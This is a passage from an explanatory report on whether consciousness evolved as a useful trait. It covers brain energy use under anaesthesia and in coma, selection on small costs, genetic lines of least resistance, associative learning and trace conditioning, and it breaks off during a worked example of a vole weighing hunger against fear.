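One way to estimate how much energy consciousness uses is to compare a conscious brain with an unconscious one. Shulman, Hyder and Rothman did this in *Baseline brain energy supports the state of consciousness* (2009), the paper that Bidner and Francois cite. Brain scans show that energy use falls by about 45% throughout the brain when anaesthetics make people lose consciousness. Because signalling between neurons uses nearly all of the brain's resting energy, Shulman and colleagues proposed that a high level of brain energy is necessary for consciousness.

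Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016), in *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, studied 131 patients and 28 healthy people. Some patients were in a vegetative state, in which the eyes open but the person shows no sign of awareness. Others were minimally conscious, showing some signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. A third group had recently emerged from the minimally conscious state. The researchers injected a radioactive form of sugar and used a scanner to measure how much of it the cortex took up in the less damaged half of the brain.

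A threshold of 42% of normal brain metabolism correctly distinguished vegetative from minimally conscious patients 88% of the time. It also predicted recovery. Of the 11 patients diagnosed as vegetative who were above the threshold, eight had regained awareness a year later and three had died.

The table also includes figures from *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness*, a review of this research. The comparison is rough because the figures from Stender and colleagues are for the cortex, while the others are for the whole brain.

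| State | Energy use compared with healthy waking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep without rapid eye movements (non-REM) | about 77% | *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness* |
| Recently emerged from the minimally conscious state | 63% | Stender and colleagues |
| Minimally conscious state | 56% | Stender and colleagues |
| General anaesthesia | 45% to 55% | *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness*; Shulman and colleagues |
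| Coma | about 40% | *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness* |
| Vegetative state | 38% | Stender and colleagues |

These numbers suggest that a brain needs a certain amount of energy to be conscious. But a healthy person in deep sleep uses more brain energy than a minimally conscious patient who can follow a moving object, and an anaesthetised person uses about as much as that patient. Stender and colleagues accordingly call sufficient energy "necessary (but not sufficient)" for regaining awareness. They also say that their study cannot show whether the fall in energy use causes the loss of awareness or results from it, though they think research on anaesthesia suggests that it is the cause.

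### The cost that matters

Even if a brain does need a lot of energy to be conscious, this is not the cost that the evolutionary argument requires. Selection works on differences between rival animals, and the figures in the table compare different states of the same kind of animal. For selection to remove consciousness because it was expensive, there would have to be a rival that managed equally well without it and used less energy. So the relevant cost is:

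**the energy used by the animal's actual brain, minus the energy used by the cheapest unconscious brain that would make the animal behave in the same way.**

Whether experience uses extra energy depends on how much energy an unconscious brain would need to do the same job as ours. If it would need less, experience uses energy that selection could in principle save. If it would need the same amount, experience adds nothing to the energy that the animal's brain needs anyway, so the brain's energy use is no evidence that experience is useful. The unconscious brain could also need more, in which case experience would save energy.

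Huxley compared feelings to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to move the train. The whistle uses steam from the boiler, so removing it would save some fuel. The rattle of the pistons doesn't move the train either, but an engineer can't save fuel by removing the rattle and leaving the pistons as they are. If experience is like the whistle, the argument from energy cost works, and the comparison undermines Huxley's own view, because selection ought to remove a useless feature that wastes energy. If experience is like the rattle, the brain processes that produce it use the energy.

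We can't determine which of these is right by comparing waking with anaesthesia, because anaesthesia suppresses other abilities along with consciousness. An anaesthetised rabbit's brain uses about half as much energy, but the rabbit also can't see a fox, remember where its burrow is or run. The 45% that Shulman and colleagues report includes the energy used for all those abilities. Comparisons with patients in a vegetative state have the same problem, because their brains have lost a great deal besides awareness.

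The drugs also have effects unrelated to losing consciousness, and these account for some of the energy saved under anaesthesia. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* describes an experiment in which researchers scanned 39 healthy people at different doses of two anaesthetics, propofol and dexmedetomidine. Blood flow, which rises and falls with brain activity, dropped across much of the cortex and in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The drop appeared even at doses that only sedate people, and researchers could not tell from it whether someone could still respond.

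#### Dreaming

Shulman and colleagues define a conscious state as one in which a person or animal can respond meaningfully to stimuli. Someone who is dreaming doesn't respond, but dreams are experiences. During REM sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams, the brain uses about as much glucose as it does when they are awake. By Shulman and colleagues' definition, a dreamer in REM sleep is unconscious but saves almost no energy, so consciousness would take almost no extra energy.

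It makes more sense to count the dreamer as conscious, in which case REM sleep seems to support the idea that energy use follows experience rather than responsiveness. That idea may be right, but a dreaming brain is also constructing scenes, recalling people and producing emotions, and this activity would use energy whether or not anyone felt it. People woken from non-REM sleep also sometimes report dreams, even though their brains were using about a quarter less energy than when awake.

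#### Ketamine

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that often gives people vivid, dreamlike experiences while they are unaware of their surroundings. Unlike most anaesthetics, it tends not to lower the brain's energy use. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports an experiment in which researchers gave 160 healthy men either a placebo or one of four drugs, at doses meant to make half of them unresponsive. They classed a man as disconnected if he didn't respond to spoken commands and later said he had been unaware of his surroundings.

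With three of the drugs, the thalamus used less glucose in disconnected men than in men who were still responsive. With S-ketamine, a form of ketamine, there was no such difference. Only 20 men received it, compared with 40 for each of the other three drugs, so the researchers might have missed a small effect. Still, ketamine is a reason not to assume that a person who doesn't respond has no experience, or that losing touch with the world always saves energy. An estimate of how much energy consciousness uses would also be different with propofol than with ketamine.

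#### Perceiving one thing more

Comparing brains that are awake throughout gives a better estimate of the relevant cost. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* (Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell, 2008) uses recordings of neurons in primates to calculate how much energy use changes when an animal consciously perceives something. It covers seeing that a pattern is moving, feeling a change in the frequency of a vibration, and hearing a sequence of tones separate into two streams. In each case the energy used by the relevant part of the cortex changed by less than 6%. One reason is that some neurons fire more and others fire less, which partly cancels out.

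This comparison avoids the main problem with anaesthesia, but it still isn't the subtraction in the definition. An animal that has noticed a movement can act on it, so the two brains being compared don't support the same behaviour. The calculation also gives only the energy used by one more perception in an animal that is already conscious. Being conscious at all could take much more energy, or it could take no separate energy.

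### Is there a separate cost at all?

Mikhalevich accepts the first premise as a reasonable rule for spotting adaptations whose function is unknown, but objects to the second. She writes that consciousness may be costly, either because it uses energy or because it interferes with another valuable function, but that these claims "require independent evidence that we do not yet have."

The word "independent" matters because brains use a lot of energy and consciousness depends on them in some way, but it doesn't follow that consciousness itself takes much energy. That would be true only if it used energy beyond what the brain would use without it. Mikhalevich gives a useful example in a different context. Suppose all bird feathers were blue because of a quirk in how they develop, and the colour made no difference to flight. Growing feathers would still take energy, but we wouldn't count it as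 energy spent on being blue, because growing the same feathers in red would take just as much.

A defender of the argument could reply that we should expect experience to use some energy, since almost everything an organism does requires it. That is true of processes such as the firing of neurons, but it is not clear that experience is a further process on top of the firing. If pain is identical to some activity in the brain, it uses exactly the energy that activity uses, and the question is whether the activity is useful. If pain is something extra that a law of nature attaches to the activity, the neurons use the same energy with or without it. The argument works best if the brain has dedicated machinery for producing experience and could do its other work without that machinery. Nichols and Grantham inferred something like this separate system from patients with brain damage, but the evidence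 for it was weak.

Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka criticise a very similar argument about curiosity, though they do not discuss why consciousness evolved. Animals often explore when there is no food or other reward to be had. Many researchers have found this puzzling because they assumed that exploring uses energy and must therefore bring a long-term benefit that outweighs it. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka argue that a brain uses nearly as much energy when it isn't exploring. There is therefore little selection pressure against exploring, and evolution may favour it for what the animal learns. More generally, the extra energy an activity takes depends on what the animal would otherwise have done, and a resting brain still uses a lot of energy.

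Brains still use a lot of energy, as Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka point out. They think strong selection on how brains are built explains why thinking takes so little extra energy. One could therefore argue that consciousness takes a lot of energy because it needs more brain structure, such as extra neurons or longer connections, and that comparing energy use between tasks would never reveal this. Jamadar and colleagues do report that signalling in the regions that support complex thought uses up to 67% more energy than in regions that handle sensation and movement. But nobody knows whether experience needs these regions. Even if it does, they also support complex thought, so the extra energy may not be for experience.

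Small animals make it even harder to infer that consciousness uses a lot of energy from the fact that brains do. Vallortigara (2020), in *Lessons from miniature brains*, argues from studies of invertebrates that basic cognition needs little neural machinery, and that bigger brains probably store more memories rather than think in more advanced ways. He also suggests that feeling may be linked to a mechanism that lets a moving animal tell the effects of its own movements from changes in the world. If he is right, an animal with a tiny brain might have experiences, and most of the energy a human brain uses would go to something other than consciousness. This is only a hypothesis, but anyone who attributes the human brain's energy use to consciousness has to assume that something like it is false.

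A trait can also have disadvantages besides the energy it uses. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka mention that an animal busy with one thing may fail to notice a predator or miss a chance to eat. For example, an animal absorbed in its pain might be slower to escape. But these disadvantages raise the same difficulty, because an unconscious animal whose brain gave the injury the same priority would also be slow to escape.

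### Selection, chance and small costs

Suppose that consciousness does use energy of its own, but very little. Population genetics gives a rough way to check whether selection would still act on it. Chance also affects which animals leave offspring, and it matters more than selection when a difference in fitness (the expected number of offspring) is below about 1/(2N), where N is again the effective population size.

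Suppose that, in an imaginary species with an effective population size of 10,000, a useless trait reduces its bearers' fitness by 0.001, or 0.1%. The threshold is 1/20,000, or 0.00005. This reduction is 20 times as large, so selection should be able to remove the trait.

The first mutation to remove the trait would still probably fail, because most new mutations disappear by chance while they are rare. If each copy raised fitness by 0.001, a new copy would have about a 1 in 500 chance of taking over the population, compared with 1 in 20,000 for a mutation that made no difference. If the mutation arose at the rate that Culver and colleagues use for damage to eye genes, 1 in 100,000 per generation, the species would produce a successful copy about once every 2,500 generations. That copy would then need roughly 20,000 generations to spread. This is a long time for one species, but complex animals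 have existed for more than half a billion years.

The threshold depends heavily on population size. For the cave fish with an effective population of about 200, it is 0.0025, so a cost of 0.001 would be too small for selection to act on reliably. Culver and colleagues mention an analysis which found that blindness needed an advantage of about 0.01, four times the threshold, to spread through a cave population, partly because sighted fish keep arriving from the river.

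So the argument from cost doesn't require consciousness to use much energy. If using 0.1 per cent more energy meant having 0.1 per cent fewer offspring, a tenth of the extra energy the body uses during hard thinking would be enough in the larger population. The effect on offspring would depend on how scarce food was, though, and an animal with plenty to eat might lose none.

A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it assumes mutations can remove the trait and leave everything else as it was. Even the eyes and pigment of cave fish don't seem to be separable from other traits. Changing the activity of the gene *sonic hedgehog* affects eyes, jaws and taste buds. Mutations in *oca2* make cave fish albino, and river fish given mutations in the same gene lost their pigment and also slept less. Selection acts on the total effect of a mutation, so it can't keep the benefits without the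 harms.

Nobody knows of a mutation that would remove experience and leave perception, memory and choice intact, or whether one is possible. If experience is a by-product of the processes that make an animal good at perceiving and choosing, a mutation that removed it would probably damage those processes too. Suppose the mutation saved enough energy to raise fitness by 0.001 but made the animal slightly worse at finding food, which lowered fitness by 0.002. The net effect would be a loss of 0.001, and in the population of 10,000 selection would remove the mutation, even if experience itself did nothing. Selection has kept the polar bear's coat heavy for the same reason.

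## Would evolution have found an easier way without consciousness?

So far in this report, "the path of least resistance" has meant saving energy. People also use the phrase to argue that evolution would have found an easier way to keep animals alive than making them conscious, if there had been one. They may mean any of three things.

Three claims about why consciousness evolved need different evidence. Some argue that consciousness is necessary. They reason that if unconscious animals could have done as well on less energy, selection would have produced them, so there must be something that only a conscious animal can do. Others argue only that consciousness was convenient, because ancestral animals already had most of the parts and a conscious brain was the easiest solution to build from them. The third claim, from physics, is that brains, like all natural systems, use up the energy available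 to them in the least possible time.

### Could unconscious animals have done as well for less?

The argument that experience is necessary goes:

1. If an unconscious brain could do everything that a conscious brain does and use less energy, selection would have produced it in place of the conscious one.
2. Some animals have conscious brains.
3. So no unconscious brain could do everything that theirs do and use less energy.

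Even if both premises are true, experience may not be necessary, because an unconscious brain might do the same job with the same energy. In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini imagine two animals that search for food in exactly the same way but whose brains work out the search differently. Selection can't favour one over the other unless one has some other advantage, such as using less energy. If conscious and unconscious brains were equal in this way, an animal's ancestors might have become conscious just because that kind of brain happened to arise first.

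The first premise is also doubtful. Selection can only act on variants that already exist in a population, so an unconscious brain that used less energy would have had to arise by mutation before selection could favour it. It would also have had to evolve gradually, with the animals at each stage doing about as well as their rivals. In mammals, a nerve to the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart and climbs back up. The detour is several metres long in a giraffe, but no series of small, useful changes seems to lead to a direct route.

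Biologists often picture a landscape in which each place is a combination of traits and its height is how well animals with that combination reproduce. Selection moves a population uphill from wherever it starts, so the population can get stuck on a low hill when reaching a higher one would mean first going down into a valley. An unconscious brain that uses less energy might be on a hill that our ancestors never reached.

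Evolution is less likely to have missed an easier alternative by bad luck if consciousness evolved several times. According to Amitani (2022), in *Do New Evolutionary Studies of Consciousness Face Similar Methodological Problems*, several prominent recent accounts agree that vertebrates, arthropods such as insects, and cephalopods such as octopuses are probably all conscious. These groups have very different nervous systems and may have become conscious separately. But we would see the same pattern if consciousness were a by-product of complex brains.

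### Necessary for any creature, or only for animals on Earth?

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini distinguish strong and weak readings of adaptationism, the view that consciousness evolved because it did something useful. On the strong reading, some mental processes can't happen without experience in any creature. This contradicts conscious inessentialism, the claim that no intelligent activity requires experience. On the weak reading, animals on Earth need experience for certain tasks because of how they evolved, but a different kind of creature could do the same tasks without it.

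They compare the weak reading to a claim about DNA. Organisms on Earth can't reproduce without it, but a machine or a very different organism might copy itself in some other way. DNA still has a function, and experience could have one in us too, even if it was never the only way to do the job.

Their main objection to the strong reading is that computers and robots can already play chess, solve problems and sense their surroundings, and we can explain everything they do without supposing they feel anything. They wrote this in 2015, and machines can now do far more. A defender of the strong reading must either find an ability that no unconscious machine could have or argue that any machine with the ability would be conscious. The second argument is hard to test without an independent way to tell which machines are conscious.

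Machines are less of a problem for the argument about brains that use less energy. If a computer did a task without experience but used a thousand times as much energy as an animal, it would refute the strong reading for that task. But it wouldn't show that an animal without experience could have done the task using less energy.

The relevant energy cost of consciousness is the energy a conscious brain uses minus the energy an unconscious brain would use to produce the same behaviour. If the strong reading is true, no unconscious brain could produce that behaviour, so there is nothing to subtract.

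The weak reading fits better with how selection works, but it implies that experience was not inevitable. If evolution had gone differently, creatures with all our abilities might have felt nothing. Some species might even do unconsciously what others do consciously. So even if consciousness was the easiest route for evolution, that can't establish the strong reading, just as the use of DNA in every known cell doesn't show that no other molecule could store genes.

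### Genetic lines of least resistance

Many genes, including some of those in the cave fish, affect more than one trait, so when selection changes one trait, others change too. "It's easier to change along some directions than others," the biologist Dolph Schluter told Discover in *Natural Detours*. The easiest direction is the combination of traits in which a population has the most inherited variation, which biologists call the genetic line of least resistance.

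The standard way to predict such changes is the Lande equation:

**response = G × selection gradient**

The response is how much the average of each trait changes in one generation. *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) defines the selection gradient as a measure of how relative fitness changes with each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of the inherited variation. It gives the variance of each trait (how much it varies) and the covariance of each pair (how much the two vary together).

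Suppose that skill at finding food and a useless by-product that uses energy each have a variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.8. Animals that inherit more skill therefore tend to inherit more of the by-product. Selection favours skill with a gradient of +1 and opposes the by-product with a gradient of −0.3. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The responses are:

- Skill: (1 × 1) + (0.8 × −0.3) = 0.76
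- By-product: (0.8 × 1) + (1 × −0.3) = 0.5

The by-product increases even though selection opposes it, because selection for skill raises it by 0.8 and selection against it lowers it by only 0.3. With these selection gradients, the by-product would increase at any covariance above 0.3. In this population, 90% of the inherited variation lies along the line on which both traits rise together, so that is its line of least resistance.

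A by-product that lowers fitness can therefore spread without ever being useful, but it may not last. Suppose skill reaches a level beyond which more of it brings no benefit. The gradient for skill falls to zero, while the gradient for the by-product is still −0.3, so the equation gives a response of −0.24 for skill and −0.3 for the by-product. As skill drops below its best level, selection pushes it back up. Over many generations the population keeps its skill and loses the by-product, because a few animals inherit a lot of skill and little of the by-product.

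If the covariance were exactly 1, there would be no such animals. Both traits would rise by 0.7 at first and would always change together. The by-product would last as long as the skill was worth having, like the whiteness of horns that can only be white.

### Do real populations follow these lines?

In *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, Schluter (1996) studied threespine sticklebacks, small fish that colonised the lakes and streams of British Columbia after the last ice age. He bred fish from one lake, raised 67 families in the laboratory and compared parents with offspring to work out how five traits were inherited together. Fish that inherited narrow mouths also tended to inherit many long gill rakers, the comb-like structures in the throat. This combination, along with some differences in body shape, accounted for 71% of the inherited variation in the five traits.

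Other stickleback populations differed from one another in almost the same combination of traits. The line along which they differed was 18 degrees from the line of least resistance, compared with about 68 degrees for two unrelated directions. When Schluter added published data on finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice, the average angle was 35 degrees. The bias seemed to last for at least four million years.

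Schluter's two main explanations are that inherited variation steers evolution, or that selection shaped both the variation within populations and the differences between them. For example, a lake may contain some food that suits fish with narrow mouths and some that suits fish with wide ones. Selection could then favour both kinds of mouth within one population and later favour a different kind in each of two new species. His data can't rule out this second explanation. But if inherited variation does steer evolution, a population that could evolve in either of two directions will tend to take the one closest to the direction in which it has the most inherited variation, even if the other would leave it better adapted.

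An experiment on nematode worms comes closer to the worked example. In *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* (Mallard, Afonso and colleagues, 2023), three populations lived in increasingly salty conditions for 35 generations and then at a constant high salt level for 15 more. The researchers estimated how selection acted on body size and on how often the worms switched between staying still, moving forwards and moving backwards.

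Selection seemed to favour worms that more often started moving backwards from rest, and to oppose those that more often started moving forwards from rest. But worms that inherited more of one tendency also inherited more of the other, and both increased. The populations changed mainly in the direction in which they had the most inherited variation. However, the estimates of selection on individual traits are too uncertain to show clearly that a trait spread against selection.

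Evolution doesn't always take the easiest direction. In *Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation*, Rohner (2025) studied a dung beetle that people accidentally brought from the Mediterranean to the southeastern United States in the 1970s. Females dig with shovel-like front legs. Rohner used small random differences between a beetle's left and right legs to find which changes of shape come most easily as the leg develops. Leg shape also varied most between families in these ways. But the differences that have evolved between northern and southern populations since the beetle arrived were unrelated to these easy changes.

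### Could this be how consciousness spread?

Consciousness that used a lot of energy could have spread like the by-product in the example. But if it was loosely linked to a useful skill, selection would probably have had time to separate the two. The bias that Schluter found covers only about four million years, while some accounts date the first consciousness to about 540 million years ago. Consciousness that has lasted that long is more likely to be useful, to use almost no extra energy, or to be very hard to separate from something useful.

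Nobody has measured a covariance between consciousness and any other trait. Schluter could count the gill rakers of parents and their offspring, but nobody knows how to measure a fish's consciousness. There may also be no variation to measure. Biologists define heritability as the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences, and, as Amitani explains, this share is undefined if the trait is identical in every member of a population. If all sticklebacks are equally conscious, we can't learn how consciousness is inherited by comparing families.

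Amitani uses the philosopher Robert Brandon's standards for a complete explanation of an adaptation, which call for evidence that selection occurred, the environmental reason for it, evidence that the trait is heritable, facts about the population and evidence of which version of the trait came first. Biologists have nearly all of this for plants that tolerate heavy metals in the soil around mines. In one study, plants without the tolerance died at up to nearly ten times the rate of those with it.

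Amitani then applies the standards to the theory of Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who argue that consciousness first appeared in early vertebrates. They have good evidence about how nervous systems changed, but very little about heritability, population size or differences in fitness between individuals. Amitani doesn't think this is a serious problem for the theory as a whole, because the claim that consciousness was useful is only a small part of it, but the popular chain of reasoning depends on that claim.

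### Was experience the easiest thing to build?

Whether experience was convenient depends on what parts animals already had. Feinberg and Mallatt give one of the more detailed accounts, in which Cambrian predators and prey were under pressure to sense each other better, and eyes and brains improved together. Lancelets, small fish-like relatives of the vertebrates, have eyes too small to form an image. The fossil animal *Haikouella* had eyes a fifth of a millimetre across, which were probably also too small, while those of early vertebrates were a millimetre or more.

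Larger eyes were useful only with a brain that could process images. In vertebrates, the cells that process vision are arranged roughly like the scene. If you look at a bicycle, the cells that respond to the pedals lie between those that respond to the two wheels. Feinberg and Mallatt argue that maps like this helped animals combine their senses into a model of themselves and their surroundings, and they count such maps among the features that mark consciousness.

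The parts were therefore small eyes, other senses and nerve circuits that controlled movement. The meaning of the convenience claim depends on whether the animals already felt anything when they used these parts.

If animals already had feelings, convenience might explain why selection put those feelings to a new use, but not why animals had them in the first place. Zietsch's account of pain, for example, starts with sensations that are neither good nor bad and explains how they come to feel unpleasant. It doesn't explain why animals have sensations at all. Similarly, an animal that already felt hunger could use the feeling to choose between plans, roughly as the argument from the motivational regress requires, but this wouldn't explain why the animal felt hunger.

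If the parts were not felt, which is closer to Feinberg and Mallatt's view, we have to explain why combining them produced feeling and why combining them without it would have been harder. This is difficult because animals also had plenty of unconscious machinery to build on. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini give the example of breathing, which requires a complex control system but is unconscious most of the time. We can also breathe consciously, so one body can do the same job both ways. Nobody has worked out how a lancelet's brain could have become an unconscious brain with a lamprey's abilities, so nobody can say whether that would have been harder than the path evolution took.

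Perhaps some law of nature makes any brain with detailed enough maps conscious, so evolution couldn't have built an unconscious brain with the same maps. Selection could still have favoured the maps alone, with experience as a by-product. So even if a conscious brain was the easiest to build for that reason, this wouldn't show that experience is useful.

### Do brains use up energy in the least time?

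The physicist Annila (2016), in *On the Character of Consciousness*, argues that consciousness follows from a law that governs all natural processes. Free energy, in his sense, is energy that is available to drive change, such as the chemical energy in sugar or the difference in electric charge across a nerve cell's membrane. He holds that every system uses up free energy in the least time. (His definitions differ from those in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle.)

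In one of Annila's equations, the quantity of a product changes at a rate proportional to the free energy available for making it. The product could be, for example, the store of chemical messengers that a nerve cell releases to signal to its neighbours. The rate also depends on the mechanism that makes the product, such as an enzyme. Energy flows along the fastest available routes, and Annila regards natural selection as an example of this. He thinks consciousness combines what an animal senses with what it remembers, so that the animal acts coherently and uses energy sources more effectively than it would without consciousness.

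This is almost the opposite of the popular claim. People who say that evolution takes the path of least resistance usually mean that it avoids wasting energy, while Annila's law is about using energy up quickly. The two are compatible, since an animal with an efficient brain may find more food, have more offspring and so use more energy overall. But Annila's law alone doesn't show that consciousness must be worth its energy.

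The law also doesn't distinguish conscious systems from others. Annila writes that a bacterium is conscious of sugar and that an ion (an electrically charged atom or molecule) is conscious of the forces that act on it. He also says that a society can literally be conscious. He accepts that this resembles panpsychism, the view that mind is present in everything, although he prefers to call a system conscious when it is integrated and uses free energy coherently. His equations set no minimum for integration or coherence. A fire uses up the free energy in a field of dry grass much faster than rabbits do. If the rabbits are conscious and the fire isn't, the difference must come from something other than speed.

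Annila argues that experience is private because each system has its own unique exchange of energy with its surroundings. If your eye absorbs a photon, nobody else's can. But the same is true of two stones lying in the sun, and Annila admits that his approach doesn't immediately explain the felt qualities of experience. He also claims that a zombie couldn't use free energy as well as a conscious creature, but this needs a separate argument because the equations contain no term for experience.

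Annila says his theory can be tested because it would be false if anything turned out not to consist of quanta, which he takes to be the basic units of everything. That would test his physics, but the theory could pass whether or not rabbits feel anything.

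## What might experience do for an animal that learns and chooses?

Annila's equations apply to a grass fire as well as to a rabbit. People who think experience is useful usually start from abilities that the rabbit has and the fire lacks, such as learning from what happens to it and choosing what to do next. They disagree about which of these abilities experience helps with, and therefore about which animals have experience and when it began.

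### Learning about things never met before

A young bird that eats a wasp and gets stung has to learn about the combination of stripes, buzz and smell, which it had never met before and was born with no reaction to. If it avoids everything yellow, it will miss ripe fruit, and if it avoids everything that buzzes, it will miss harmless flies.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, call an open-ended ability of this kind unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features that separate it from simpler learning:

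1. The animal can learn about a compound of several features, such as the wasp's stripes, buzz and smell.
2. The compound can be new to the animal.
3. What the animal has learned can support further learning (second-order conditioning). Once the bird fears wasps, it can learn to avoid the hollow tree they fly out of, although no tree has ever hurt it.
4. The animal can link two events with a gap in time between them, such as a taste and a pain that starts after the taste has gone (trace conditioning).
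5. The animal can quickly revise how good or bad something is. If a hawk settles near a good feeding place, the bird stops going there.

A bird that can tell apart ten colours, ten shapes, ten sounds and ten smells could meet 10,000 combinations, any of which might predict something good or bad. "Unlimited" means that no animal could live long enough to form every association it is capable of.

Birch and colleagues list eight capacities that they think most researchers would accept as together enough for consciousness in a living thing. These include binding features into whole objects, attending to some things and ignoring others, holding information over time, and distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world. They argue that an animal needs all eight for the open-ended kind of learning called unlimited associative learning. To learn about wasps, for example, a bird has to bind the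 stripes to the buzz, pick the wasp out from the leaves and remember it until the sting. So if researchers find this kind of learning in an animal, they have good evidence that the animal is conscious. If researchers don't find it, the animal might still have some simpler kind of experience.

This makes the learning a marker of experience, but doesn't show that the learning is a benefit of it. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, argue that anyone who accepts the marker should count the advantages of this learning among the functions of consciousness. But in Mikhalevich's imaginary world where every feather is blue, feathers are a perfect marker of blueness, and blueness still doesn't help birds fly. Jablonka and Ginsburg avoid this problem by holding that the processes behind the learning constitute experience, so experience can't be a by-product of them. But the usefulness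 of the learning doesn't establish that these processes constitute experience.

The argument also depends on how much researchers agree. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, argues that this learning clearly counts as evidence of consciousness on only a few theories. Birch and colleagues accept that their approach is incompatible with higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. A bird could learn about wasps without representing itself in this way.

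Researchers have only indirect evidence that any animal can combine second-order learning, learning across a gap in time and learning about new compounds. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have shown all three, but in separate experiments, and in 2020 Birch and colleagues knew of no test that combined them. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about new compound patterns by sight and do second-order learning with smells. They may also learn across a gap with smells, but it is hard to be sure that a smell has gone when the next event begins.

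From this evidence, Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have unlimited associative learning, while sea slugs and nematode worms do not. That would mean it evolved three separate times. They place the first origin in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, partly because fossil brains of Cambrian arthropods and vertebrates seem to have the right organisation for it. They think this kind of learning then helped drive the rapid diversification of animals, as predators found new ways to hunt and their prey had to adapt.

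This learning would also have had a drawback. An animal that can recognise a predator from part of a pattern, such as faint vibrations in the ground, will often flee from harmless passers-by. Missing a real predator is worse than fleeing for nothing, so some false alarms are worth having, but constant stress damages health. Birch and colleagues therefore predict that the gene networks behind learning evolved together with those behind forgetting. If geneticists confirm this, they will know more about the history of learning, but not whether the first animals to learn this way felt anything.

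### Can people learn across a time gap without noticing?

Researchers have to test the link between learning and experience in people, because only people can tell them what they experienced. Most of this work concerns trace conditioning. In a typical experiment, a tone sounds and then a puff of air hits the person's eye. After enough repetitions, the person blinks at the tone. In trace conditioning, the tone stops perhaps a second before the puff, whereas in the simpler version, delay conditioning, it is still sounding when the puff arrives.

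*Fishnition*, a paper on cognition and consciousness, describes an experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire in which people learned to blink at a tone that was followed by a puff of air. When a gap separated the tone from the puff, people learned only if they could report that the tone predicted the puff. In delay conditioning, which has no gap, they learned without knowing this. Clark and Squire also studied patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs for remembering events. According to *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*, these patients learned at a normal rate in delay conditioning but failed to learn across a gap. Some researchers concluded that honeybees and fruit flies must be conscious, since they can learn across a gap too.

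Other findings count against that conclusion. *Fishnition* cites evidence that trace conditioning works when experimenters mask the first stimulus, usually by showing something else straight afterwards so that people don't notice it. It also cites trace conditioning in patients in a vegetative state. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* (2024) accepts that healthy, awake volunteers need awareness to learn across the gap, but mentions reports of the same learning under anaesthesia and during sleep.

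This evidence varies in strength. Some of the patients may have been aware without being able to show it. In one study of vegetative and minimally conscious patients, those who learned better were more likely to recover. Sleepers may have heard the tones in a dream. The reports from anaesthesia are harder to dismiss, although people given ketamine can have vivid experiences while unresponsive.

The masking results may depend on the stimulus. Discover's *An Objective Measure of Consciousness* describes a scientific review that found trace conditioning without awareness with frightening pictures, such as snakes, but no good evidence of it with neutral ones. This difference matters for unlimited associative learning, which requires learning about things to which the animal has no prior reaction. The magazine's writer, however, considers it a fairly fine distinction.

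Peter Lovibond and David Shanks dispute this contrast. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, they think nobody has proved that people can learn without awareness, even in delay conditioning. If awareness accompanies that kind of learning too, the gap in time is not a dividing line. But *What Is It Like to Be a Bass* lists many cases of simple conditioning that seem to occur without experience. In one, experimenters removed the midbrain and forebrain of cats. The cats slowly learned that one of two tones predicted a shock, and when the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the swap. So an animal can revise what a signal means with very little brain, at least if it has plenty of time.

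In this debate, "awareness" can also mean either consciously perceiving a stimulus or knowing that it predicts another. In masking experiments, people don't consciously perceive the stimulus. Clark and Squire's participants could hear the tone, but some didn't know that it predicted the puff of air. Someone can experience both a hundred times without noticing that they go together, so Clark and Squire's result links learning across a gap to knowledge that a person can report, which is closer to access consciousness than to experience. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* reports that people who understand the connection do better than people who don't, possibly because they sometimes blink on purpose.

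*Animal sentience*, a paper on which animals can feel, treats honeybees' ability to learn links between events separated by a gap in time as weak evidence by itself. The evidence would be stronger if bees also had other abilities that awareness seems to help with in people. Birch and colleagues make a much stricter prediction. If a stimulus is masked, or shown in the blind area of someone with blindsight, the person should be unable to do any advanced kind of learning with it, although simple associations may still form. One clear success with a neutral stimulus would count heavily against using advanced learning as a marker of consciousness.

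### Comparing hunger with fear

An animal that has learned what is good and bad for it still has to choose when it can't have everything. A hungry vole may have to choose between staying safe in its burrow and going out for seeds while an owl hunts nearby. Food and safety are different kinds of thing, so the vole's brain needs some way to compare them. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency, a single scale on which animals compare unlike needs.

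Some invented numbers illustrate how such a scale would work. Staying in the burrow is worth 0 points. The seeds are worth 10 points to a vole that has just eaten and 40 points to one that has gone a day without food. An owl attack is worth −500 points. If the chance of an attack on each trip is 4%, the danger lowers the trip's value by 0.04 × 500 = 20 points.

| Situation | Food | Danger | Total | Better choice |
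|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, 4% chance of attack | 10 | −20 | −10 | Stay |
| Hungry, 4% chance of attack | 40 | −20 | 20 | Go |
| Hungry, owl has just called, 10% chance of attack | 40 | −50 | −10 | Stay |

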